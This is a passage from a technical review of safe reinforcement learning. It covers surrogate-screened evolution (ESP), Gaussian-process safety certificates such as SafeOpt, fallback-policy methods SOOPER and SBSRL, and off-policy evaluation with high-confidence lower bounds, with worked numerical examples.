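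The initial random agents run without screening. In cart-pole they play 25 episodes, and the pole almost certainly falls in every one. A company with records of past decisions can skip these random trials, because the original form of ESP starts by training the Predictor on such records. The benchmarks do not test that case.

Once the Predictor is in place, ESP ranks policies but has no threshold for rejecting them. It runs the elites because they score better than the rest of the population, even if all 50 policies are bad. Ranking is enough to improve a population, but a safety check has to determine whether the best candidate is good enough.

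The ranking also does not account for uncertainty. Suppose the Predictor predicts a return of 150 for one policy, which could be wrong by 5, and 155 for another, which could be wrong by 100. ESP ranks the second policy higher, although it might return only 55. Francon and colleagues mention confidence intervals as a possible extension, to help people who use the Predictor's advice.

Another weakness is that candidates are scored only on states that earlier agents visited. Suppose all recorded states lie within one unit of the track's centre. A candidate balances the pole well there but drifts slowly to the right and leaves the track after 150 steps. Its score doesn't include what it does two units from the centre, because no earlier agent went there. The drift appears in the records only after the candidate has run.

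TRPO's theorem accounts for this problem by penalizing large policy changes. ESP has no such penalty, so it can send a very different policy to a real trial. It does keep the policy with the best real results so far among the parents, which preserves past progress but does not limit the risk of the next trial.

Screening still removes many bad trials. The clearest support comes from the comparison with direct evolution in cart-pole, where both methods evolve the same kind of network and differ mainly in where they score it. Direct evolution runs every offspring, while ESP scores 250 policies on the surrogate and runs five. This difference and ESP's lower regret are reasonable evidence that ESP wastes fewer real episodes on poor policies in simple tasks. This evidence doesn't set an upper limit on how badly an elite policy may behave.

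### How demanding were the tests?

Cart-pole is so easy that an agent can solve it without learning. In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) drew 10,000 sets of random weights for a network without hidden layers and ran each for 20 episodes. More than 3% of these networks solved the version of cart-pole that Francon and colleagues used. Oller and colleagues call the task trivial and probably unsuitable for testing sophisticated methods.

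If 3% of random policies solve the task, a random population of 50 has a 78% chance of containing at least one solution. The exact rate may differ for ESP's networks, which had a hidden layer. But the experiment may largely have tested whether the Predictor could pick out a good policy that was already in the population. This is useful for screening, though it is probably much harder when good policies are rare.

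EVOTER applies the same approach to rule-based policies. Shahrzad and colleagues trained a surrogate model, the Predictor, on 100 examples of random actions, and evolution using it solved cart-pole in three generations. Direct evolution reliably needed no more than five, so the surrogate saved few generations. Both methods found nearly the same policy, a single rule that compares the pole's angle with the cube of the cart's velocity.

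DQN and PPO were also weak baselines for sample efficiency because they are model-free. PILCO, an older method, learns a model of how the system moves, keeps track of the model's uncertainty and uses the model to improve the policy between trials. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015) reports a test on a physical cart-pole whose pole starts hanging down, which is a harder task than the benchmark ESP used. PILCO learned to swing the pole up and balance it in a handful of trials totalling 17.5 seconds of experience. In ESP's benchmark, a step represents 0.02 seconds, so a single round of 25 full episodes lasts 100 seconds.

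Evolutionary search can work with equally little data. In *Black-Box Data-efficient Policy Search for Robotics* (2017), Chatzilygeroudis, Rama and colleagues combined it with a model that also estimates its own uncertainty. Their method needed about five episodes, or 20 seconds, for the swing-up task in simulation. Versions that ignored the uncertainty needed more data and gave less consistent results. Francon and colleagues note that PILCO becomes too slow to compute for systems with many variables, but cart-pole has only four.

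A more recent surrogate method has been tested against stronger competing methods. In *Surrogate-Assisted Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning Based on Autoencoder and Hyperbolic Neural Network*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) screen policies that have millions of weights. One network compresses a policy's weights into a short description, and a second uses that description to estimate how likely the policy is to be better than average, so the surrogate doesn't have to predict actions or states. Only the most promising policy in each batch of offspring gets a real evaluation.

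On nine of ten Atari games, this method had a higher average score than PPO and two recent methods, PLASTIC and STORM. But according to the results table, the evolutionary methods used 100 million game frames and the others used 40 million. Li and colleagues justify the 2.5-fold difference by the extra computing that gradient-based training needs for each frame. That is fair if computing is the main expense, but on a physical robot the frames themselves are expensive, and the scores do not show that the method needs fewer of them. Li and colleagues did not measure safety in these experiments.

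### Water treatment and readable rules

The water industry offers a more realistic test of ESP. Drinking water needs enough chlorine to kill germs but not so much that it causes harm, and nobody can experiment freely on pipes that supply a city. *Leveraging Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription in Multi-Objective Chlorination Control Systems* (Monsia, Francon and colleagues, 2025) is a short report on using ESP in a competition on a simulated network. The researchers ran four rounds, optimised two of the five objectives, and called their results preliminary. Violations of the chlorine limits hardly differed between the final policies, which they took as a sign of "little, if any learning".

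*Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026), by Monsia, Young and colleagues, is a later, fuller study. Its surrogate predicts how chlorine levels and water flows change over the next five minutes. Feeding each prediction back in lets it follow a candidate policy through the states that policy would cause, which the cart-pole Predictor could not do. Each of the ten rounds scored 350 policies for 50 generations on the surrogate. The five best then ran in five scenarios of EPANET, a detailed but slow simulator of water networks, and data from those runs were used to retrain the surrogate.

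A surrogate's errors accumulate as it simulates a policy over many steps. One version of the surrogate had a squared error of 271 over 50 steps, or about four hours. After Monsia and colleagues also trained it on sequences of its own predictions, the error fell to 43. The single-step error was nearly the same in both versions. A surrogate can therefore predict single steps accurately and still be unreliable for evaluating a policy over several hours.

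The final test was one three-day scenario that neither the surrogate nor the policies had met before. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Controller | Violations of chlorine limits | Infection risk | Chlorine used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant injection, 0.3 mg/L | 0.114 | 5.160 | 1,296 |
| Constant injection, 250 mg/L | 0.840 | 3.612 | 1,080,000 |
| Random injection, 0 to 250 mg/L | 0.408 | 4.431 | 533,400 |
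| PPO | 0.114 | 5.160 | 3,637 |
| Policy evolved on the surrogate | 0.463 | 3.627 | 484,300 |

Monsia and colleagues' conclusion that their evolved policy outperformed PPO holds only for infection risk. PPO broke the chlorine limits far less, used less than 1% as much chlorine, kept chlorine levels more even across the network and injected chlorine more steadily. It did so by injecting almost nothing, which leaves people exposed when contamination occurs. A controller evolved with all its objectives added into one reward failed in the same way, so the advantage of their policy may come from treating the objectives separately. Their policy does improve on constant injection at 250 mg/L, with about the same infection risk, 45% fewer violations and less than half the chlorine.

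The surrogate's predictions became smoother than the true chlorine levels as training went on. Monsia and colleagues see this as another case of helpful regularisation, because smooth predictions encourage steady injections. But a short spike in chlorine can break the upper limit, and a model that leaves out spikes will underestimate such violations. The first training data came from random injections of up to 1,000 mg/L, while the target range in the water is 0.2 to 0.4 mg/L. No water company could start that way on a real network, so the first surrogate would have to come from a simulator or from past operation.

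Another line of work lets people check a policy before its trial. Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2025), in *Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription*, use EVOTER's readable rules as the Prescriptor. They write that the search can respect cost or safety limits and that the approach carries "low on-line risk". In a set of rules for treating diabetes, one condition depended on the patient's race, and doctors could see and remove that condition. Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, turn existing neural networks into readable rules, but so far only for classifying medical data.

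The evidence for the treatment rules is weak. The 2025 paper is three pages long and reports no trial with patients. Its best diabetes policy reached 99% on two goals, sending patients home and avoiding readmission, compared with 78% and 60% in the historical records. Without a trial, the 99% must come from a model's predictions. In the earlier EVOTER experiment on the same kind of records, the Predictor classified about 80% of test cases correctly, too few to support a 99% success rate.

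## How can a model's uncertainty turn screening into a guarantee?

ESP's surrogate predicts a return for each policy but gives no error bar, so a policy can be chosen for a real trial because of a badly wrong prediction. If the model also gives a reliable error bar, an engineer can reject every policy whose worst plausible outcome is unacceptable. Several methods that do this have a proof that, with a probability chosen in advance, every policy they run while learning is safe. However, the proofs hold only if the error bar meets strict conditions, and most of the experiments on robots use models that are not known to meet them.

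### A prediction with an error bar

A Gaussian process (GP) is a statistical model that estimates an unknown function from limited, noisy measurements. For each input, it returns a mean, which is its best estimate, and a standard deviation, which indicates how far off that estimate may be. PILCO, the data-efficient method from the physical cart-pole test, uses a GP to predict how the system moves.

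The designer chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which sets how closely the function's values at two inputs are related. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = s² exp( −(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²) ),

where s is the typical size of the function's departures from its average and ℓ is the distance over which its values stay similar. Suppose the average is m and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of ν. After a single measurement y at the input x<sub>1</sub>, the GP predicts

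μ(x) = m + (y − m) k(x, x<sub>1</sub>) / (s² + ν²) and σ²(x) = s² − k(x, x<sub>1</sub>)² / (s² + ν²).

With more measurements the formulas keep this form, with vectors and matrices in place of the single numbers.

A walking robot, for example, might have a dial that sets its stride from 0 to 20. Each trial produces a stability score, and a score below 50 counts as unsafe. Before any trial, the designer expects a score of about 60, give or take 20, and sets ℓ = 2 and ν = 2. The first trial, at setting 3, scores 72. The GP then predicts 71.9 ± 2.0 at setting 3, 70.5 ± 9.6 at setting 4 and 61.6 ± 19.8 at setting 7, where each error bar is one standard deviation. The trial has barely changed the prediction at setting 7. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of data and shrinks as data accumulate.

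The score y appears in the formula for the mean but not the standard deviation, so a surprising result does not widen the error bar. If the designer sets ℓ too large, the GP overestimates how similar distant settings are, and its error bars stay too narrow until someone refits the kernel.

### How SafeOpt certifies new settings

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, use these error bars to decide which settings are safe to try. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, looks for the setting x with the highest value f(x), but every setting it tries must satisfy f(x) ≥ h, where h is a safety threshold. It needs at least one setting known to be safe and an upper limit L on how much f can change per unit of x.

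The algorithm turns the GP's prediction into an interval from l(x) = μ(x) − bσ(x) to u(x) = μ(x) + bσ(x), where b sets the level of caution. If the interval contains the true value, then f(x) is at least l(x). Since f can fall by at most L per unit, its value at another setting x′ is at least l(x) − L|x − x′|. The setting x′ is therefore safe whenever

l(x) − L |x − x′| ≥ h.

SafeOpt certifies a setting x′ if this holds for at least one previously certified setting x, and it tries only certified settings.

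For the walking robot, let h = 50, L = 10 and b = 2, and let the dial move in steps of 0.5. The table lists a series of trials that move towards the upper end of the dial.

| Trial | Setting | Score | Interval after the trial | Lower end | Highest certified setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 72 | 71.9 ± 4.0 | 67.9 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 80 | 79.8 ± 4.0 | 75.8 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 62 | 62.1 ± 4.0 | 58.1 | 7.5 |
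| 4 | 7.5 | 58 | 58.1 ± 3.6 | 54.5 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 58 | 58.1 ± 2.7 | 55.4 | 8.0 |

After the first trial, the lower end of the interval is 17.9 above the threshold. This allows a move of 1.79 units, which certifies settings up to 4.5. The high score at 4.5 allows a much longer step. The steps get shorter nearer the boundary, and after the fourth trial the lower end is 54.5, too low to certify setting 8.0. The fifth trial repeats the same setting, which narrows the interval and raises its lower end enough to certify 8.0.

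SafeOpt chooses each trial from two groups of certified settings. The first contains settings that might be the best, because the upper end of their interval is at least as high as the highest lower end of any interval. The second contains settings that might enlarge the safe set, because a result at the upper end of their interval would certify a new setting. SafeOpt picks the setting with the widest interval across both groups. In the example, it would therefore also run trials at the low end of the dial and around the peak.

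Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting SafeOpt tries is safe and the algorithm eventually gets as close as desired to the best setting it can reach by safe steps. That setting may not be the best overall. If the robot's score drops to 40 at setting 10 and climbs to 95 at setting 16, SafeOpt never reaches setting 16. No other method with the same knowledge could safely reach it either, because nothing measured before the dip shows that the settings beyond it are safe.

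The certificates can be wrong if L is set too low. After the second trial, SafeOpt approves a jump from 4.5 to 7.0. If the score could fall by 15 points per unit, it might be as low as 38 at 7.0. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* criticises this use of smoothness because it adds a critical parameter that someone has to set, and relies on the GP's intervals instead. Sui and colleagues also mention certifying a setting when its own interval lies above the threshold. In the example, this method would approve settings up to 4.0 after the first trial, compared with 4.5 under the slope limit. This method removes L but makes safety depend more heavily on the kernel.

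The proof also requires very wide intervals. In the theorem, b is the square root of

2B + 300 γ<sub>t</sub> log³(t/δ),

where B bounds how irregular the function is, t counts the trials and γ<sub>t</sub> measures how much t trials could reveal about the function. With t = 10, δ = 0.1 and γ<sub>t</sub> = 1, b is at least 171. An interval of 171 standard deviations on each side would certify nothing in the example. The value of 2 used above is far more practical, but the theorem does not cover it.

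SafeOpt suits a machine with a few adjustable numbers. It models only how the score depends on the settings and doesn't use data from within a trial. A neural network policy has thousands of weights, and a tiny change in them can ruin its return, so the Lipschitz constant L would have to be very large and each trial would show almost no other policies to be safe. Methods for full policies therefore model how the system moves and use that model to predict what a new policy would do.

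### Screening policies by predicted risk

Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (2017), in *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*, add a safety check to PILCO. Their GP predicts how the state changes in one time step. Feeding each prediction back into the model gives a forecast for the whole episode, with a bell curve for the state at every step. If q<sub>t</sub> is the share of the curve at step t that lies in the safe region, the predicted probability of a safe episode is

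Q = q<sub>1</sub> × q<sub>2</sub> × … × q<sub>T</sub>.

Polymenakos and colleagues run a policy only if Q, the product of its probabilities of being safe at each step, is above 0.9. A policy that is 99% safe at each step has a Q of 0.904 over 10 steps and would be run, but over 20 steps its Q falls to 0.818 and it would be rejected. Multiplying the probabilities probably overstates the risk in most cases, since a car that is safe at one step is usually safe at the next too. The model's bell-curve predictions can cause errors in either direction. If a car may pass a junction either well before or well after another car, a single bell curve puts its most likely position in between.

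The search for a new policy maximises R + ξQ, where R is the predicted return and ξ is the weight on safety. If the best policy found fails the check, the algorithm raises ξ and searches again without running that policy on the real system, whereas ESP would run it whether or not it passed. If the policy passes, the algorithm runs it, uses the data to improve the GP, and lowers ξ if the policy is safer than the check requires.

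In the main test, the agent controls one of two simulated cars approaching a junction. Polymenakos and colleagues compared their method with versions of PILCO that use a fixed penalty for danger and run every policy the search produces. Each version had 48 training runs with up to 15 trials per run.

| Method | Trials | Collisions | Collisions per trial | Task loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
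| Fixed penalty, weight 1 | 720 | 614 | 85% | 5.06 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 10 | 720 | 32 | 4.4% | 9.87 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 20 | 720 | 81 | 11% | 9.96 |
| Screening with adaptive weight | 526 | 30 | 5.7% | 8.89 |

A fixed weight of 10 was slightly safer per trial than screening. But nobody would know beforehand that 10 was a good choice, and doubling it led to more collisions. In one of the 48 runs, the search never found a policy that passed, so the car made no trials.

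A heating task shows the benefit more clearly. Two rooms share one air supply, and the controller has to warm the first from 15°C to 20°C without letting the second go above 20.5°C. Plain PILCO broke the limit in 4.5 of its 5 episodes on average. The screened version never broke it, and its average temperature error was 0.95 degrees, compared with 0.94 for plain PILCO. A version with a fixed penalty also stayed within the limit, but its error was 1.24 degrees.

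On a simulated swimming robot, one in ten of the screened episodes bent a joint too far, the highest rate the check allows. This excludes the first ten episodes, which used random actions. At a 10% risk per trial, ten trials have a 65% chance of at least one violation. Q is a probability computed from the GP, so if the GP is wrong about the dynamics, the check does not limit the true risk.

### What calibration means

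To turn predicted risk into a guarantee, the model's error bars have to contain the truth. Let f be the unknown rule that maps a state and an action to the next state, apart from random noise. After n episodes the model predicts a mean μ<sub>n</sub> and a standard deviation σ<sub>n</sub>. The model is calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(s, a) − μ<sub>n</sub>(s, a)| ≤ β<sub>n</sub> σ<sub>n</sub>(s, a)

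for each number in the state, for all states and actions, and after every episode.

The model's uncertainty bound has to hold everywhere at once. This is much stricter than an ordinary 95% interval, which may miss the truth in one place out of twenty. A search through thousands of policies tends to find such places, because an error that hides a danger makes a policy look better than it is.

For GPs there is a theorem that provides this. In the version that Vignola and colleagues use, the multiplier is

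β<sub>n</sub> = B + √( 2 (γ + 1 + ln(D/δ)) ),

where D is the number of variables in the state, γ again measures how much the data could have revealed, and B limits how irregular the true dynamics are by the standard of the chosen kernel. With B = 1, γ = 10, D = 4 and δ = 0.05, the error bars are about 6.5 standard deviations wide on each side. The designer has to supply B. A finite set of measurements cannot confirm it, because the system may behave irregularly in a place where nobody has measured.

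*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) proves that an agent with a calibrated model can stay within an expected-cost budget in every episode. The agent first explores the most uncertain of the policies that are safe under all plausible models, and only then pursues reward. On two small simulated tasks with Gaussian-process models, the agent incurred no cost while exploring, but a version that ignored the model's uncertainty did. A neural-network version for robots with cameras first needed 200,000 steps of data collected without safety limits. Afterwards it still sometimes exceeded its budget, though less than competing methods did.

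### When to hand over to the fallback policy

A method that approves or rejects whole policies has to reject one that is excellent for most of the episode and doubtful at the end. SOOPER, the method of Wendl and colleagues, lets such a policy run and replaces it only when necessary. The fallback policy is a cautious one from a simulator or from past data. Before each step t, the agent checks whether

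C<sub>t</sub> + γ<sup>t</sup> Q<sub>c</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>) < d.

Here γ is the discount factor and C<sub>t</sub> is the discounted cost of the episode so far. Q<sub>c</sub> is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes the proposed action a<sub>t</sub> and the fallback policy chooses all later actions. If the sum stays below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the fallback policy acts.

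Suppose the budget is 25 and the discount factor is 0.99.

| Situation | Cost so far | Pessimistic future cost | Discount | Sum | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 50 | 8 | 26 | 0.605 | 23.7 | Learning policy |
| Step 60 | 11 | 28 | 0.547 | 26.3 | Fallback policy |
| Step 60 in a later episode | 11 | 22 | 0.547 | 23.0 | Learning policy |

In the later episode the agent is in the same situation but has more data and narrower error bars, so the pessimistic estimate has fallen from 28 to 22 and the learning policy may continue.

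The rule works because it always leaves a way to finish within the budget. At the start of the episode, the fallback policy alone would stay within the budget under every plausible model. After any action that passes the check, the fallback policy could still take over and keep the expected total below d. The learning policy may visit states and incur costs that the fallback policy would avoid.

The worst of all plausible models is too hard to find exactly, so Wendl and colleagues run the fallback policy in the average model and add a penalty to each step's cost, proportional to the model's uncertainty at that step. They prove that, with the right penalty weight, the total is at least as high as the cost under the worst plausible model.

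### Learning inside the model

Between real episodes, SOOPER trains its policy in the learned model, where a crash does no harm. A simulated episode stops at the point where the fallback policy would take over in reality. The agent's final reward is a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback policy would earn from there.

Suppose a car has earned 20 points when it reaches a narrow gap. Entering the gap would trigger the fallback policy, which would earn another 30 by driving slowly, for a total of 50. If a wider route earns 65 without triggering the fallback, the agent learns to take that route. Wagener and colleagues also end the training episode at an intervention, but they let the designer choose the final reward instead of estimating what the fallback policy would earn. SOOPER applies the safety budget only through these early endings, so any standard reinforcement learning method can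 train the agent without a Lagrange multiplier.

The agent also earns a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. Without the bonus, it might never collect the data needed to show that a better route is safe. As the error bars shrink, the fallback policy takes over less often. Wendl and colleagues prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

Researchers tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, two walking robots, a robot navigating among hazards, and a race car. To imitate the gap between a simulator and reality, they trained each fallback policy on altered physics, for example with a different pole length or a car whose tyres did not interact with the ground. On all five tasks, SOOPER kept its average cost within the budget throughout training and matched or beat every competing method that also kept to the budget. It did the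 same on a version of the pole task where the agent saw only small greyscale images.

The controller steered a physical remote-controlled race car, acting 60 times a second, and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs with different random seeds, the car never broke the cost constraint and ended with about twice the reward of its fallback policy. Wendl and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fallback policy trained on 25,000 steps of recorded driving instead of in a simulator, and the car again improved without breaking the constraint.

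In further tests, when simulated episodes continued after a handover, the agent never learned to avoid the fallback policy, and its learning policy kept proposing unsafe behaviour on the pole and race car tasks. A fallback that only braked also kept a navigating robot safe, but the robot learned more slowly than with one that could already do a similar task. When the learning policy started from scratch, it failed to learn the task within 200 episodes, even with a good fallback. Much of SOOPER's success on these tasks therefore depends on what the fallback policy can already do.

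### Testing one policy on many models

SBSRL, a method from Vignola and colleagues, screens policies without the uncertainty penalty. It draws M models of the system at random, all plausible given the data, and simulates each candidate policy in every one. A policy may run on the real system only if its expected cost is at most d − Δ in all M models, where Δ is a small safety margin.

Suppose the budget is 25, the margin is 2, and a policy for the race car has predicted costs of 12, 15, 14, 31 and 13 in five models. In the fourth model, the tyres grip less and the car slides into an obstacle. SBSRL rejects the policy because 31 is above 23, the budget minus the margin, even though the average cost is only 17. If later drives show that the tyres grip well, the fourth model changes to fit the data, and the same policy may pass.

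The proof relies on at least one of the sampled models being very close to the real system, which is likely if M is large enough. Δ covers the remaining difference. A policy that passes in every model must also pass in that one, so it is safe on the real system, even if we don't know which model is the close one.

SBSRL also explores without a bonus. Among the safe policies that pass through states where the model is uncertain enough, it picks the one with the highest predicted reward. Learning stops when no such policy remains.

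On two simulated tasks with GP models, pendulum swing-up and cart-pole swing-up, SBSRL kept to the budget in every episode and came close to the best possible return. When Vignola and colleagues enforced the constraint only on the GP's mean prediction, the agent violated it on both tasks. The two versions had the same data and planner and differed only in whether they took the uncertainty into account.

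The race car experiment used five neural networks instead of the GP, and the car had to follow the same kind of course as in SOOPER's experiment. The cost was the energy lost in collisions. The budget of 15 allowed light contact with the tyres, so a run could include a few bumps and still meet the constraint. After training on 25,000 recorded steps, the car drove 75 episodes in each of three runs, improved on its starting policy and stayed within the budget. The version that used only the average of the networks' cost estimates had higher costs during training.

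### What the proofs assume

The theorems for SOOPER and SBSRL assume a calibrated model, a known limit on how irregular the dynamics are, and an initial policy that is safe for every system compatible with the prior knowledge. The system must also return to a starting state after each episode, and both groups name learning without resets as an open problem. Even then, both guarantees cover only the expected cost.

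The initial policy can be hard to find because it has to stay within the budget for the whole range of possible errors, not just in the designer's best simulator. For its simulated tasks, SOOPER trains such a policy by randomly varying the simulator's physics and adding extra cost wherever the variants disagree. If the range of variation is too narrow, the fallback policy may be unsafe. Wendl and colleagues found some tolerance in practice. Their agents stayed within the budget even when the researchers added random disturbances of up to an eighth of the full range to every action, although the fallback policies had never encountered any.

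Few of the experiments use the exact algorithm that the proof covers.

| Experiment | Model | Does a proof cover it? | Was the budget exceeded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActSafe, two small tasks | GP | Approximately | No |
| ActSafe, robots with cameras | Neural ensemble | No | Sometimes |
| SOOPER, simulated tasks and race car | Neural ensemble | No | No |
| SBSRL, pendulum and cart-pole | GP with 30 samples | No | No |
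| SBSRL, simulated tasks and race car | Five neural networks | No | No |

A neural ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. The standard deviation of their predictions is the error bar. Ensembles can handle far more data and variables than a GP, but no theorem guarantees that the true value lies within the range of their predictions. Five networks trained on slow driving may all predict that the car also grips the road at high speed, so the error bar would be small at the speeds where driving is dangerous.

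Engineers can check an ensemble's intervals on data held out from training. If only 700 of 1,000 measured outcomes fall within its 90% intervals, the engineers can widen the intervals until about 900 do. This corrects the intervals on average in the region the data come from, but the guarantee requires them to be right everywhere, including where the next policy will take the robot.

Even the GP experiments on SBSRL fall outside its theorem. The required number of models is

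M ≥ log δ / log( 1 − exp( −D (B²/2 + φ) ) ),

where φ is larger the closer a sampled model has to be to the truth. With D = 4, B = 1, δ = 0.05 and a modest φ of 2, this is about 66,000. Vignola and colleagues used 30 and acknowledge that the theoretical number can be large. In the main experiments they also drew fresh samples at every time step, which is quicker but not what the proof assumes. A version that sampled as in the proof, though still with only 30 models, did not violate the constraint either.

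SOOPER's theorem likewise requires a heavy uncertainty penalty. For a discount factor of 0.99, four state variables, error bars of 6.5 standard deviations, random noise of 0.1 and a maximum cost of 1 per step, the penalty's weight is about 19,000. An uncertainty of just 0.001 per step would then add 19 to each step's cost, and the fallback policy would almost always stay in control. Wendl and colleagues instead tune the weight. On the cart-pole task, larger weights kept the agent within the budget more consistently but lowered returns.

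The theorems still explain why the methods should work and which ingredients matter. The experiments support this explanation, since removing the pessimism led to violations for both ActSafe and SBSRL. But for the race cars, the evidence of safety is eight training runs of SOOPER and SBSRL on one type of small vehicle, plus the repeat with recorded driving. This evidence is encouraging but far weaker than a guarantee of safety with probability 1 − δ.

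### Cheaper error bars

Researchers use neural ensembles mainly because GPs are slow. A GP's computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so the race car's 25,000 steps of data take more than 15,000 times as long to process as 1,000 steps would. A fast predictor with proven error bars would close part of the gap between theory and practice.

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) achieves this for a simpler kind of problem. In its example, a rover explores a map divided into cells without knowing which are safe to enter. The method estimates a cell's safety as a weighted average of the measurements within a fixed distance λ. It stores a few running totals for each cell, and a new measurement changes only the totals of nearby cells, so an update takes no longer after a million measurements than after ten.

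The error bar for a cell is

Lλ + (a term for measurement noise),

where L again limits how fast safety can change from place to place. The noise term shrinks with more data, but the first term stays, because the average includes cells that differ from the one in question. A smaller λ reduces it, but leaves fewer measurements to average.

The rover enters a new cell only if the cell is certainly safe under these error bars and a safe route leads back from it. SafeOpt does not need the second condition because an engineer can turn a dial directly to any certified setting, while a rover has to drive to a cell and could get stuck. Murali and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the rover never enters an unsafe cell. Neither SOOPER nor SBSRL has such a guarantee for every step.

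In tests on artificial maps and real terrain data from Mars, the method found nearly three times as many safe cells as a GP-based one, in a fraction of the time and without a violation. It requires L but not B, the bound on irregularity that GP methods rely on. It also assumes a finite number of states and exact knowledge of where each action leads. A rover that drives slowly from cell to cell may come close to meeting these assumptions, but a race car making 60 decisions a second does not, because its controller has to learn where its actions lead.

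## Can records of past decisions show that a new policy is safe to try?

Hospitals, factories and websites often have thousands of records of decisions made under their current policy. Off-policy evaluation uses these records to estimate the return of a different policy without running it. In its basic form, it needs no model of how the system changes, so it does not depend on the calibrated error bars that SOOPER and SBSRL assume. But it works only if the old policy often took the actions the new one would take.

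### Reweighting the past

Importance sampling gives more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy would produce more often. Let π<sub>b</sub> be the old policy and π<sub>e</sub> the new one. An episode with T steps gets the weight

w = [π<sub>e</sub>(a<sub>1</sub>|s<sub>1</sub>) / π<sub>b</sub>(a<sub>1</sub>|s<sub>1</sub>)] × … × [π<sub>e</sub>(a<sub>T</sub>|s<sub>T</sub>) / π<sub>b</sub>(a<sub>T</sub>|s<sub>T</sub>)],

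and the estimate from n episodes with returns R<sub>1</sub>, …, R<sub>n</sub> is

Ĵ(π<sub>e</sub>) = (w<sub>1</sub>R<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>R<sub>n</sub>) / n.

The formula leaves out how the system responds to actions, because those probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel.

Suppose doctors gave drug A to 10 of 100 similar patients and drug B to the other 90, and 8 patients on A and 54 on B survived. A new policy would give A with probability 0.9. To estimate survival under the new policy, we count each patient on A 0.9/0.1 = 9 times and each patient on B 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 times. The estimated survival rate is (8 × 9 + 54/9)/100 = 78%, compared with 62% under the old policy. One more death among the ten patients on A would lower the estimate by nine percentage points.

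When an episode contains several decisions, the ratios multiply. If the old policy chose an action with probability 0.1 and the new one chooses it with probability 0.9, an episode that takes this action ten times in a row has a weight of 9<sup>10</sup>, or about 3.5 billion. About 93% of the new policy's ten-step episodes would contain the action at least eight times, but only one in 2.7 million of the old policy's would. A set of 10,000 records therefore almost certainly contains no such episode, and the estimate comes out far too low. If one does appear, its weight is at least 531,441, and it almost completely determines the estimate. The estimate is still correct on average over many hypothetical sets of records, but this is little help when only one set is available.

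The effective sample size measures how serious the problem is. A common formula is (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights). In the drug example it gives 12, so the 100 records give about as much information as 12 patients treated under the new policy.

### Four repairs

Per-decision importance sampling multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step, because later actions cannot affect it. This makes the estimate steadier when rewards arrive throughout the episode, but does not help when the only reward is for surviving to the end.

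Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. This keeps the estimate within the range of the observed returns but adds some bias. A few episodes can still dominate the estimate.

A doubly robust estimate starts from a model's prediction and uses the weights only to correct the model's errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) computes it backwards from the end of each episode:

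V<sub>DR</sub>(t) = V̂(s<sub>t</sub>) + ρ<sub>t</sub> [ r<sub>t</sub> + γ V<sub>DR</sub>(t + 1) − Q̂(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>) ],

where V̂ and Q̂ are the model's predictions and ρ<sub>t</sub> is the ratio for step t. Suppose a model predicts 70% survival on drug A and 60% on drug B, and so 69% for the new policy. Eight patients on A survived instead of the predicted seven. The correction is 9 × 1/100, which brings the estimate back to 78%. The method is accurate if either the model or the old policy's probabilities are right. But if the new policy always picks one action and the doctor picked another, ρ<sub>t</sub> is zero and only the model's prediction remains.

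Fitted Q evaluation does without weights. It trains a network on the records towards the target

y = r + γ Σ<sub>a′</sub> π<sub>e</sub>(a′|s′) Q(s′, a′),

which is DQN's target with the maximum replaced by the new policy's own average. The weights can no longer explode, but the network has to predict correctly for actions that are rare in the records. The state must also contain everything that matters for what happens next.

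All four methods assume that the records include every factor that influenced both the decision and the outcome. A computer can log the probability of each action it takes, but when doctors made the decisions, researchers have to estimate these probabilities and may not know why a doctor chose a treatment.

### Deploying only above a lower bound

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) turns these estimates into a test. The user sets a minimum return, usually that of the current policy, and an error probability δ. The algorithm uses a fifth of the records to choose one promising candidate policy, and the rest to compute a lower confidence bound on that candidate's return. If the bound reaches the minimum, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found".

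The records used to search for a new policy have to be separate from the records used to test whether it is safe. Testing two policies on the same data can double the chance of accepting a bad one, and a search may go through thousands of policies.

The strictest of the paper's three bounds scales all returns to lie between 0 and 1 and cuts every weighted return off at a value c. If Y is the average after cutting and s² the variance, the lower bound is

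Y − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √( 2 s² ln(2/δ) / n ).

For δ = 0.05, the middle term is about 8.6c/(n − 1). With 40 test episodes and c = 5, this term subtracts 1.1, which is more than the highest possible return, so no policy can pass. With 4,000 episodes, it subtracts 0.01. A smaller c shrinks the deduction but also cuts off the heavily weighted episodes that would show the new policy's advantage. This is why the algorithm often returns "no change" when there is little data.

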